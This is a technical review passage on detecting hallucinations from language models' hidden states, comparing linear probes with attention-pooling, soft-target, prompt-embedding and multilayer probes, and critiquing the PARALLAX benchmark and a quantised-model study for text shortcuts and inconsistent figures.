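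The paper gives other reasons to think the signal is genuine. Probes trained on random labels scored 0.500, which rules out some errors in the procedure but not a shortcut in the real labels. The pattern appears in all three models, but a shortcut would too, since the models read the same text. Removing δ destroys detection, but that would happen with any labels.

The fourth reason is an experiment in which the researchers added multiples of δ to the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B while it answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Pushing the states away from the errors raised accuracy and pushing towards them lowered it, with a total range of 0.058. Ten random directions produced no such trend. This is evidence that δ affects the model's choice of answers. However, δ came from TruthfulQA's own answers, so a push towards the wording of its correct answers might also have raised accuracy.

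Moving along the logistic regression's weights had a weaker and less regular effect. Marks and Tegmark had also found that δ usually changed a model's true-or-false verdicts more than logistic regression's direction did. The two-number example may explain this difference. The direction (1, −0.8) is better for detection because it subtracts formality, but pushing a hidden state along it also changes formality.

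The results for small models are another reason for caution. A probe on Qwen2 0.5B, the smallest of the 25 models Lee and colleagues tested, scored 0.865 on TruthfulQA, 0.926 on HaluEval and 0.910 on FaithDial. A model that small stores few facts, so the probe may be separating responses partly by wording or plausibility.

In a pilot study, δ carried over poorly to generated text. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct wrote 817 answers to TruthfulQA questions, 447 of them correct. The best paired-example probe had scored 0.943 for this model and dataset, but δ from the paired examples scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, slightly below chance. The δ calculated from those answers was almost at right angles to the first, with a cosine of −0.095. Lee and colleagues do not report results for logistic regression trained on the generated answers, so the pilot does not establish whether a simple probe would also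 be enough there.

### From one dataset to another

The mean shift δ also differs between datasets. The absolute cosine between two datasets' shifts averaged 0.12, compared with 1 for shifts along the same line and about 0.013 for random directions. The cosine between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories was 0.85.

They take this as a sign that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination, with its own direction. But both halves of TruthfulQA share writers and conventions, so a difference in style between datasets would produce the same pattern. HaluEval and FaithDial both contain dialogue replies, yet their directions were the least alike of the three pairs in every model, which makes the first explanation less likely.

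Probes transferred poorly to a new dataset, even when adapted with 500 labelled examples from it. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC averaged 0.703 over the six pairs of training and test datasets, and the best pair reached 0.746. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.931.

Truth directions can carry over further when the text is more uniform. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons using "larger" and "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". On Llama 2 13B and 70B, these probes classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. For these transfer tests, they used δ without the correction for correlations, which they applied only when the test data came from the same source as the training data. Correlations learned from one dataset may not hold in another, so the correction that makes logistic regression so accurate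 within a dataset could reduce its accuracy on other datasets.

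## Probes that learn which tokens to weigh: a case where the richer detector wins

Lee and colleagues found that a linear probe was sufficient when it read the last token of a finished response. A detector that works before the model answers has only the prompt, and it is not obvious which tokens it should read. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) compares a probe that learns how to weight each token with a linear probe on the average of the tokens. The learned weighting did better in 14 of 15 main tests, by more than 0.10 AUROC in six of them.

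A richer probe can improve on a linear one by choosing which tokens to use, combining the numbers in a hidden state nonlinearly, or learning from better labels. New detectors often change several of these at once, so a better score than a linear probe's is not enough to tell which change helped.

### The attention-pooling probe

The attention-pooling probe adds one learned list of numbers, the query *q*, to a linear probe. If h_j is the hidden state of token j at some layer, then

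α_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

h̄ = Σ_j α_j h_j

P(error) = sigmoid(w · h̄ + b).

The query *q* gives every token a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear layer is applied to the weighted sum of the hidden states. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 8,193 trainable parameters, about twice as many as a linear probe. If *q* is all zeros, every token gets the same weight, and the probe is equivalent to a linear probe on the average hidden state.

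Suppose the prompt "Who was the mayor of Tiztoutine in 1950?" has nine tokens, and w · h is 3 for "Tiztoutine", a town the model knows little about, and 0 for the other eight. With *b* = 0, averaging gives a score of 0.33 and an error probability of 0.58. If q · h is 4 for the town and 0 elsewhere, the learned query gives the town 87% of the weight, and the error probability is 0.93. If a 100-token passage comes before the question and its tokens also score 0 on both, averaging gives 0.51, close to the 0.5 for no signal, while the learned query still gives 0.73.

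A linear probe can make up for a small average with larger weights, but these also magnify the random variation in all the other tokens. Averaging works better on real prompts than in this example, because the model attends to the town's name while processing later tokens, so their hidden states carry some of the same information.

An attention-pooling probe computes the weights α with a single query learned from error labels, and uses them only to average hidden states. It does not take the model's own attention weights as input, as Lookback Lens does.

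### A small gain in the early comparison

In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues compared linear and attention-pooling probes on Llama 2 13B's news summaries, dialogue replies based on a supplied sentence, and restaurant descriptions. Three annotators marked each response, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two had marked it. Each probe scored every token, with the pooling probe averaging over the response so far. An ensemble version combined the outputs of probes from every layer using logistic regression. The table gives F1 for finding the marked passages, with partial credit for partial overlap.

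| Detector | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags at the best rate | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Linear, best layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Attention-pooling, best layer | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Linear, ensemble | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Attention-pooling, ensemble | **0.55** | **0.81** | **0.56** |

Both kinds of probe used the same labels and training procedure, with no penalty on large weights, so this comparison nearly isolates the effect of the choice of tokens. That choice adds 0 to 0.02, no more than combining linear probes across layers does. This task left little to gain from choosing tokens, though, because each label concerns the current token, which the linear probe already reads.

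Choosing tokens should matter more when one label covers a whole response. CH-Wang and colleagues trained only pooling probes for that task, so there is no linear score to compare. The ensemble reached F1 scores of 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 on the three tasks, above an expert human's 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79. When the researchers trained it on a set of the same size with errors they had created by editing the data, its score on natural errors in restaurant descriptions fell from 0.90 to 0.71. This supports the earlier doubt about observer probes tested only on errors written on request.

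### Predicting an error from the prompt

Miftakhova and Zaytsev asked five small models to give short answers to questions about a supplied passage. The questions came from SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the last of which requires combining several facts. The probes read only the prompt, so a system could look up more material or switch to a stronger model before generating an answer. The table gives AUROC. The last row for each dataset uses a different kind of label, described below.

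| Dataset and probe | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, linear | 0.640 | 0.654 | 0.565 | 0.586 | 0.703 |
| SQuAD, attention-pooling | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.654 | 0.770 | 0.852 |
| SQuAD, pooling and soft targets | **0.770** | **0.780** | **0.692** | **0.802** | **0.857** |
| NQ, linear | 0.615 | 0.594 | 0.586 | 0.634 | 0.639 |
| NQ, attention-pooling | 0.729 | 0.702 | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.790 |
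| NQ, pooling and soft targets | **0.741** | **0.716** | **0.663** | **0.712** | **0.815** |
| HotpotQA, linear | 0.596 | 0.566 | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.588 |
| HotpotQA, attention-pooling | 0.601 | **0.633** | 0.544 | 0.581 | **0.748** |
| HotpotQA, pooling and soft targets | **0.655** | **0.633** | **0.625** | **0.588** | **0.748** |

With the same labels, the pooling probe leads by an average of 0.120 on SQuAD, 0.094 on Natural Questions and 0.044 on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report a largest lead of 23.1 points (0.231), but none of their tables contains a gap that big. The largest gap in this table is 0.183 with the same labels and 0.215 with soft targets.

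On HotpotQA, the linear probe beats the pooling probe with Qwen2.5 3B, and the two nearly tie with Llama 2 7B. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the linear probe wins by 0.639 to 0.500 with Qwen2.5 3B. The pooling probe's result of exactly 0.500 suggests that it gave every prompt the same score. Its training must have failed, since a query of zeros would have made it an averaging probe.

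The linear baseline was not strong. It averaged every prompt token, including those in the passage, at the last layer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that middle layers were consistently among the best for the pooling probe, but they do not state which layer it used in the main comparison. If it used a middle layer, part of its lead over the baseline comes from the choice of layer. They also did not try the simplest alternative to averaging, a linear probe on the prompt's last token, which can draw on everything before it.

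Regularisation was also weak. The strongest penalty Miftakhova and Zaytsev tried, a weight decay of 0.0001, is roughly equivalent to *C* = 1 for this many training prompts. Rathmayr and colleagues saw full-width probes memorise their training data at that default setting, although Miftakhova and Zaytsev also stopped training when validation scores stopped improving. Their use of Adam to fit the probes may matter as well. EleutherAI's write-up *attention probes*, which covers general text classification, reports that averaging probes did better with LBFGS, a standard solver for logistic regression, than with a variant of Adam.

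Their results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, are better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. After the model has answered, there is only one answer token to choose from, and the two probes score within 0.01 of each other on all four models. Before the answer, the pooling probe leads by 0.020 to 0.224. A difference between the probes in layer or training would probably have shown up in both tests. Miftakhova and Zaytsev write that the advantage disappears on questions with one-token answers, but in their BoolQ figures it disappears only after the model has answered.

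On RAGTruth, the pooling probe leads by 0.026 to 0.063, with scores of only 0.562 to 0.673. Dubanowska and colleagues scored 0.712 for Llama 2 7B by flagging every data-to-text response, and the task is easy to identify from the prompt. Unless Miftakhova and Zaytsev left that task out, both of their probes failed to pick up an easy signal, which again suggests poor fitting.

### Learned weighting elsewhere

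In other studies, learned weighting helped less or not at all. In EleutherAI's tests, probes with eight queries mostly beat averaging, but probes with one query had mixed results. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that one-query pooling was consistently worse than a matched averaging probe at predicting safety labels. One suggested reason is that when unsafe examples are rare, the training data provides little information about which tokens the query should pick.

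*HALT* (2026), which detects errors from token probabilities instead of hidden states, compares pooling methods while keeping the rest of the detector the same. Its standard version keeps only the 15% of tokens with the highest scores. Averaging all tokens instead lowered F1 by 1.8 points, and attention pooling lowered it by 0.6. Ignoring most tokens therefore helped, but the fixed rule did at least as well as learned attention weights. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) uses a similar rule, training on the few tokens with the highest error scores.

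A learned query may also work well only on the kind of questions it was trained on. Suresh and colleagues trained attention-pooling probes on Gemma 2B's answers to TriviaQA questions. The best one scored 0.777 on new TriviaQA questions, slightly above CLAP's 0.763. On questions about cities, it scored 0.723, below CLAP's 0.790.

The choice among prompt tokens matters less once an answer exists. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) found that removing the question or the passage from a detector's input at that stage lowered AUROC by at most 0.006.

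### Soft targets

Training labels for this task usually come from one answer, which the model generates by always taking the most probable next token. Such a label can misrepresent the risk of error. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 over many wrong ones. Its most probable answer is right, so the label is "correct", although the model would be wrong in about seven out of ten random samples.

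Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers to each training question and used the share of wrong ones as the label *y*, which they call a soft target. The probe's prediction *p* then minimises

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

the usual loss for logistic regression, except that *y* can be any tenth from 0 to 1. They prove that this share is the best unbiased estimate of the model's true error rate on the question. The ten answers are needed only for training, so detection costs no more than before.

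This comparison uses the same probe throughout, so it isolates the effect of the labels. Soft targets raise the average AUROC by 0.031 on SQuAD, 0.022 on Natural Questions and 0.028 on HotpotQA, though two HotpotQA results are identical with and without soft targets, probably because of a copying error. The gains are uncertain. In a separate test of soft targets with ten samples, Llama 2 7B scored 0.591 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.655 in the main table, a difference larger than most of the gains. On MMLU-Pro, soft targets lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 0.744 to 0.570.

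Nobody trained the linear probe on soft targets, so the results do not show that it would benefit less from them. Doing so would be easy with standard software, because entering each prompt ten times, once with each sampled answer's label, gives the same average loss as soft targets.

### Adding trained vectors to the prompt

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, kept a linear probe on one token and changed the model's input. They insert a few vectors, often five, among the prompt's token vectors and run the frozen model on the result. They train the inserted vectors and the probe together so that the hidden state at the chosen token becomes easier to classify. The table gives AUROC on finished answers to trivia questions, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA).

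| Model | TriviaQA, linear | TriviaQA, PEP | GSM8K, linear | GSM8K, PEP | MedQA, linear | MedQA, PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766 | **0.793** | 0.821 | **0.879** | 0.514 | **0.519** |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762 | **0.856** | 0.776 | **0.839** | 0.700 | **0.734** |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755 | **0.868** | 0.704 | **0.783** | 0.737 | **0.838** |

Eight of the nine gains are larger than chance would explain; the exception is the 0.6B model on MedQA. In eight of nine cases, PEP given only the prompt still beat a linear probe given the finished answer.

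Mrykhin and Malykh chose the linear probe's layer on validation data but left its penalty at *C* = 1. PEP's lead over the linear probe grows with model size on all three datasets, and on TriviaQA the linear probe gets slightly worse as PEP gets better. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar pattern among their untuned Qwen probes, and tuning the penalty raised those probes' scores by up to about 0.1. Some of PEP's lead could therefore come from poor regularisation of the linear probe.

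The comparison doesn't isolate any of the three sources of PEP's gain, because the inserted vectors can change both where the model attends and how its nonlinear layers process the text, and the two probes also use different fitting software. Training is slow because every step runs the whole model. It took about 85 minutes on one GPU for the 8B model on TriviaQA, and 27 hours for the 32B model on GSM8K. The gains also transfer poorly to new datasets. When trained on two datasets and tested on the third with Gemma 3 12B, PEP scored 0.625 on TriviaQA against 0.549 for the linear probe, but only 0.516 on GSM8K against 0.568.

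### A multilayer probe on every token

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) tested whether a nonlinear probe would improve detection. They trained a small multilayer network on each token's hidden state, using long answers in which false names, dates and citations were marked. Recall here is the share of false tokens caught at a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the other tokens.

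| Test set | AUROC, linear | AUROC, multilayer | Recall, linear | Recall, multilayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | **0.953** | 0.689 | **0.702** |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889 | **0.940** | 0.610 | **0.640** |
| HealthBench | **0.965** | 0.955 | 0.735 | **0.770** |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | **0.922** | 0.173 | **0.689** |

The multilayer probe gains 0.05 to 0.09 in AUROC on three sets and loses 0.01 on HealthBench. These figures may be unreliable because the published accuracy equals the AUROC to four decimal places for both probes on all four sets. Two different measures would not match this closely, so at least one column is wrong.

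The multilayer and linear probes may also have been trained differently. Liang and Wang used a loss with four parts, one of which gives extra weight to tokens that the probe finds hard to classify. Removing that part lowered the multilayer probe's AUROC by 0.372, several times its lead over the linear probe, and they do not say whether they trained the linear probe with the same loss. Another part keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, which would be pointless if the model were frozen, as they say it is.

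In cleaner tests, nonlinearity makes almost no difference. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, multilayer and linear probes differed by at most 0.010 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and Lee and colleagues' network came within 0.002 of logistic regression. Both studies used paired examples, whereas Liang and Wang classified single tokens in freely written text, and Lee and colleagues suggest that Liang and Wang's gain depends on this difference. Training both kinds of probe with the same loss in Liang and Wang's setting would test that explanation.

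## PARALLAX: twenty-two detectors against a text-only control

Tests of linear and nonlinear probes on paired examples gave clean comparisons, but the design may make errors too easy to find. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argued in May 2026 that when a dataset supplies the answers, a detector can score well from their wording alone. Their paper, PARALLAX, compared 22 detectors on six datasets with a control that uses only text. The warning about supplied answers holds up, and a linear probe did as well as the paper's own richer probe. The paper's conclusion that most detectors fail when they can't rely on wording is much weaker, because some of its results contradict each other and other studies got very different ones.

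### How a supplied answer gives itself away

Researchers often use the term "teacher forcing" when a dataset supplies the answers and the model only processes them. The hidden state at the last token then depends on the answer's wording as well as any information it encodes about whether the answer is true. Chuang and colleagues had avoided HaluEval because a classifier could learn to recognise who wrote each answer.

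*HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT to write the wrong answers in its question-answering set and took the correct ones from an older dataset, HotpotQA. One question is about which city contains two skyscrapers. ChatGPT's wrong answer is a full sentence placing both in Albany, but a correct answer needs only "New York City". A classifier that labels short phrases as correct would get this pair right without any information about where the buildings are.

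Newer datasets have the same weakness. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words (median 67), and the correct ones averaged 35.0 (median 25).

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control, TxTemb, measures similarity between texts and uses nothing from inside the tested model. This table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for the control and some of the detectors. MedHallu and Legal cover medical and legal questions.

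| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth | MedHallu | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxTemb, text only | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA (logistic regression) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
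| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

On HaluEval, no detector in this table beats the control. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a lead of less than 0.05 over the control as a sign that a detector may be using only the text.

The control's reported AUROC of 0.98 can't have come from the formula printed in the paper, which gives both answers in a pair the same score. With that formula, the errors and the correct answers have the same set of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any number of pairs. For example, if both answers in one pair score 0.3 and both in another score 0.8, comparing each error with each correct answer gives two ties, one correct ranking and one incorrect ranking.

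It matters which calculation the control used. According to the abstract, the control exploits the true answer's presence in the prompt. If it measured how closely each response matches the true answer, it had information that a detector in real use never gets, and its score would be weak evidence about wording. That might explain the Legal results, where the control scores 0.89 and probes that read the same text score about 0.5. For HaluEval, the word count that Volodichev and colleagues used is clearer evidence, because it scored 0.970 using only the response.

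### From 0.96 to 0.62 on fresh answers

DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe. It takes hidden states from four layers, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, and compares every pair of layers. Four layers make six pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, each pair gives a difference of 8,192 numbers and two extra numbers, so the input has

6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 numbers,

which go into a logistic regression. It has no connection with the method that Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, had introduced in January. That one is a small neural network on a single intermediate layer, and it predicts whether a model can answer a closed-book question.

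When Llama 3.3 70B wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supplied answers account for most of the original score.

The drop is strong evidence that a score on supplied answers does not predict performance in use. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because fresh answers differ from supplied ones in more than wording. ChatGPT's wrong answers were written to be wrong, while a model's own errors are usually answers it treated as plausible, so they may be harder to detect even when the style is the same. Fresh answers also need new labels. In Lee and colleagues' pilot, similarly, a direction learned from supplied answers scored slightly below chance on answers the model wrote itself.

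Fresh generation doesn't remove every text cue either. *The Illusion of Progress* found that a Mistral model's incorrect answers tended to be longer than its correct ones, although the same model wrote both. A service could use that pattern by counting words, without a probe. Any test of a probe therefore needs a text-only control, even when the errors are natural.

### One layer against four

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested four methods on all twelve models, which range from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. One of them, DRIFT-concat, joins the hidden states of DRIFT's four layers without taking differences. These are the average AUROCs:

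| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, one layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT, differences between four layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat, four layers joined | **0.718** | **0.883** |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten extra answers | 0.539 | 0.557 |

SAPLMA, here a linear probe, beats DRIFT on TruthfulQA for 11 of the 12 models. On HaluBench, DRIFT leads for seven models, SAPLMA leads for four, and they tie for the remaining one. With Llama 3.3 70B, SAPLMA scores 0.911 on HaluBench and DRIFT scores 0.915, a difference that chance could easily explain. DRIFT took about eleven times as long as SAPLMA to score a response and needed almost seven times as much memory.

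The algebra makes this result unsurprising. A weighted sum of differences between layers is also a weighted sum of the layers themselves:

w · (h₂ − h₁) = w · h₂ − w · h₁.

Apart from the twelve extra numbers, a linear classifier on the differences can therefore express only what DRIFT-concat can. Differences could still help by making the classifier easier to fit, but here they did not. All three probes used the same standardisation and penalty, which makes the comparison fairer in that respect than many others. The penalty was the software's default, *C* = 1, which hurt probes with many inputs in earlier tests, so tuning it might help DRIFT more than SAPLMA.

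The simple probe, SAPLMA, does as well as the richer one, DRIFT, but on TruthfulQA neither averages much above the text-only control, which scores 0.69. The test has 1,634 examples, two for each of the dataset's 817 questions, so the answers appear to come from the dataset rather than the models, and the control's score should be about the same for every model. DRIFT's average is below the control's score, and SAPLMA's is 0.016 above it. SAPLMA clears the paper's 0.05 margin for only two of the twelve models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. DRIFT misses the margin even on Llama 3.3 70B, where it leads the control by 0.04, though the paper counts this lead as a sign of real internal signal.

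PARALLAX describes SAPLMA and DRIFT as the only consistently reliable probes and most other methods as near chance. That is roughly true on TruthfulQA, but on HaluBench HaMI scores 0.87, activation variance 0.82 and PRISM 0.80. Another of the paper's own methods, Answer Expectation, scores 0.97 and beats both SAPLMA and DRIFT, but it needs answers supplied in pairs, which a working detector would not have.

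Some of the weak scores may also reflect how PARALLAX ran the methods. HalluShift scored 0.31 on HaluBench, and reversing its scores would have given 0.69. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with the tested models writing their own responses. On TruthfulQA, MIND scored 0.75 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.81 with Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.53 in PARALLAX. HaloScope, which was also near chance in PARALLAX, did poorly in *OpenHalDet* too, averaging about 0.61 with the Llama model and 0.59 with the Qwen model across all 17 datasets.

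### Most of HaluBench is supplied answers

PARALLAX treats HaluBench as one of two datasets with freshly generated responses, and much of its case for SAPLMA and DRIFT depends on that. HaluBench's own paper describes something else. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built it from six sources:

| Source | Examples | Where the wrong answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval question answering | 10,000 | ChatGPT, on request |
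| DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | GPT-4o, altering correct answers |
| RAGTruth question answering | 900 | Natural errors by several models |

Only the last 900 examples, about 6%, are freely generated. Two thirds of the full set come from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu set aside because its wording reveals which answers are wrong. GPT-4o's changes are harder to spot, because Ravi and colleagues asked for wrong answers that differed as little as possible from the correct ones.

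PARALLAX used only about 500 of HaluBench's examples, and the mix in that sample could be different. PARALLAX could also have had each model write new answers, but those would have needed new labels. Three of the paper's results suggest that most of the answers were supplied. PARALLAX ran Answer Expectation, which requires supplied answers, on HaluBench. The best transfer between any two datasets was from HaluEval to HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.725. The best single method did about as well with 20 labelled examples as with several hundred, as one would expect if the two kinds of answer look different.

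The control might have settled this, but the paper gives two values for it. The table has 0.77, and a figure shows about 0.50. The paper's separate check of its highest scores puts DRIFT 0.144 above the control, which agrees with the table:

0.915 − 0.144 = 0.771.

If 0.77 is right, text alone accounts for about two thirds of DRIFT's margin over chance (0.27 of 0.415). DRIFT and SAPLMA still clearly outperform the control, so they may well detect something it misses. But results on HaluBench can't establish that they would detect natural errors.

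### Why RAGTruth looks undetectable

The other dataset in that group, RAGTruth, does contain natural errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and they treat this as a limit set by the dataset. But in their table, activation variance, one of their own methods, scores 0.78, and PRISM scores 0.39. The table's summary row gives 0.57 as the best result, and they don't explain why it leaves out the 0.78.

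Neither exception looks like chance, because if a third of the 500 examples contain an error, a detector with no signal would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55. The 0.78 is either a mistake or evidence against the supposed limit. A method can reach a high pooled score on RAGTruth by recognising the task, so the 0.78 may not mean that activation variance finds errors. The 0.39 is far enough below 0.5 to suggest that something reversed PRISM's scores.

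Other studies have reached far higher scores on RAGTruth with similar probes:

| Probe | Who wrote the responses | Training responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARALLAX, SAPLMA | Apparently other models | 400 | 0.46 |
| Li and colleagues, SAPLMA | The tested models | 60% of the examples | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, logistic regression | The tested model | About 2,500 | 0.795 |
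| Rathmayr and colleagues, observer probe | Six other models | 15,090 | 0.88 to 0.89 |

Training size is the most obvious difference. PARALLAX had 500 RAGTruth examples and could train on 400 of them, about a fortieth of what Rathmayr and colleagues used. With 8,192 inputs and the default penalty, a probe could easily memorise 400 examples. Where the number of training responses is known, scores in the table rise with it. But the probes also differ in other ways, and on TruthfulQA both SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best scores with only 250 examples.

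A shortage of labels also can't explain the low scores of methods that use no labels. The probability that Llama 3.3 70B gave to the response's own words scored 0.52 on RAGTruth, and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. In Li and colleagues' tests, the equivalent methods scored 0.62 to 0.74 and 0.61 to 0.71, respectively.

Part of this gap could arise because a different model wrote the responses. A model's token probabilities reflect its own uncertainty when it wrote the text, and may be less useful for detecting another model's errors. RAGTruth's human labels are for responses from six 2023 models, none of which is among PARALLAX's twelve. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu used those responses, Llama 3.3 70B only read them, even though the paper calls the dataset "live-generation". But Rathmayr and colleagues also had their observers read responses by those six models, and their probes did best of all,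 so a trained probe can work well on text that another model wrote.

PARALLAX's near-chance scores are even harder to explain because a probe that scores 0.46 has missed easy cues as well as the errors. If its 500 examples covered all three RAGTruth tasks, the probes could have used differences between the tasks, which should have lifted their scores well above 0.5. Pooling the tasks in this way inflates the scores of Dubanowska and colleagues and Rathmayr and colleagues, and any other higher scores in the table that combine them. If PARALLAX's examples were all question answering, the probes could still have used response length, which alone gave Rathmayr and colleagues a score of 0.712 on that task.

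This points to a problem with the sample, the labels or the fitting rather than a lack of information in hidden states, but it doesn't show which of the three is responsible. Training Rathmayr and colleagues' probe on 400 responses, or PARALLAX's on 15,090, would show how much of the gap comes from training data, but nobody has done either. Scoring each task separately would also help, as would having people label new responses from Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues come closest to that last test, since some of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, but their labels came from GPT-4o-mini.

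### Near-perfect scores in the quantised-model study

A month after PARALLAX, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reported some of the highest scores in this field, with linear probes reaching AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval's question answering. It tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a small graphics card. The study supplied the answers instead of having the models generate them, and it had no text-only control, so PARALLAX's warning applies directly.

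Counting words had scored 0.970 on HaluEval, so a detector can achieve nearly all of the probes' margin over chance without a language model. The remaining gap of less than 0.03 is hard to interpret because the study used 400 HaluEval answers and tested each probe on about 80 of them. The probes may be detecting truth, but results on such an easy dataset can't show that they are.

The attention result needs even more caution. The study measured how spread out each head's attention was at the last token of the answer, using the entropy of the attention weights, and averaged this over the heads. In the model's first layer, this average scored 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval. The study suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer.

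But the first layer computes its attention weights from the tokens' starting vectors, before any token has taken in information from another. The last token's query therefore depends on which token it is, and perhaps its position, but not on what the answer means. If a wrong answer is a full sentence ending in a full stop and a correct one is a name, their attention patterns will differ whether or not either is true. A name could also match the same name in the passage, which is a form of word overlap. Longer answers also add tokens to attend to, which raises the maximum possible entropy.

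On the other three datasets, which supply no passage, entropy scored only 0.489 to 0.774, even with the best of three layers. This fits the study's explanation, but it also fits a shortcut specific to HaluEval. Comparing answers of equal length that end in the same kind of token would help distinguish these explanations.

Linear probes scored 0.998 to 1.000 on a set of 400 items testing simple facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. However, the study lists only 78 facts and makes one true and one false item from each, which gives 156 items. Some of the 400 must therefore repeat or closely resemble others, and a random split would put copies in both the training and test data, which could inflate the scores.

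PARALLAX's low scores may also be wrong. PARALLAX and the quantised-model study both trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state in a compressed Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on pairs of TruthfulQA answers, but the first reports 0.656 and the second 0.914. On HaluEval, PARALLAX gives SAPLMA 0.54, while DRIFT-concat, which joins four layers of the same model, scores 0.95. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so using a single layer should not lose nearly all of the signal. SAPLMA's score may have come from fresh answers and DRIFT-concat's from supplied ones, which could explain the gap. Running both studies' code on the same answers and split, alongside a word count and a text classifier, would show which scores to trust and how much the hidden states add.

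## Where the evidence places information about truth

Attention features did about as well as hidden states in several of the earlier comparisons, but this cannot show that a transformer stores information about truth in its attention. Each layer computes its attention weights from the hidden states it receives for all the tokens, so any information about an error in those weights was already in the hidden states.

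An attention-based detector could clearly outperform a linear probe even if the probe's inputs already contained the answer. Suppose a response token carries one number, *q*, and a document token carries another, *k*. Each is either 1 or −1, and the response is supported only when they match. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of *q* and *k*, scores 0.5 because the matching pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same average as the mismatched ones. An attention head multiplies *q* by *k*, which gives 1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch, so a detector that uses the product classifies every pair correctly.

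A probe's score therefore measures what one kind of classifier can extract from the chosen tokens and layers with a limited number of labels. A hidden state can contain information that a linear probe can't easily read. Information that the probe does read easily may have no effect on what the model writes, and testing for an effect requires an experiment that changes the hidden state.

A probe might also learn to separate true from false statements itself, instead of finding the distinction in the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B random weights and training four simple classifiers on its hidden states for statements about animals. Their AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model. What the classifiers found in the trained model therefore came from its training. But training also teaches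 a model which words usually go together, so the test can't show whether the classifiers detected truth or plausibility.

*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that if every probe tried fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent.

### Middle layers

Chuang and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens on four layers at a time, using 128 of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads each time. The table gives AUROC on marked spans when the detector is trained on one task and tested on the other.

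| Layers | QA to summaries | Summaries to QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.696 | 0.640 |
| 5–8 | 0.756 | 0.701 |
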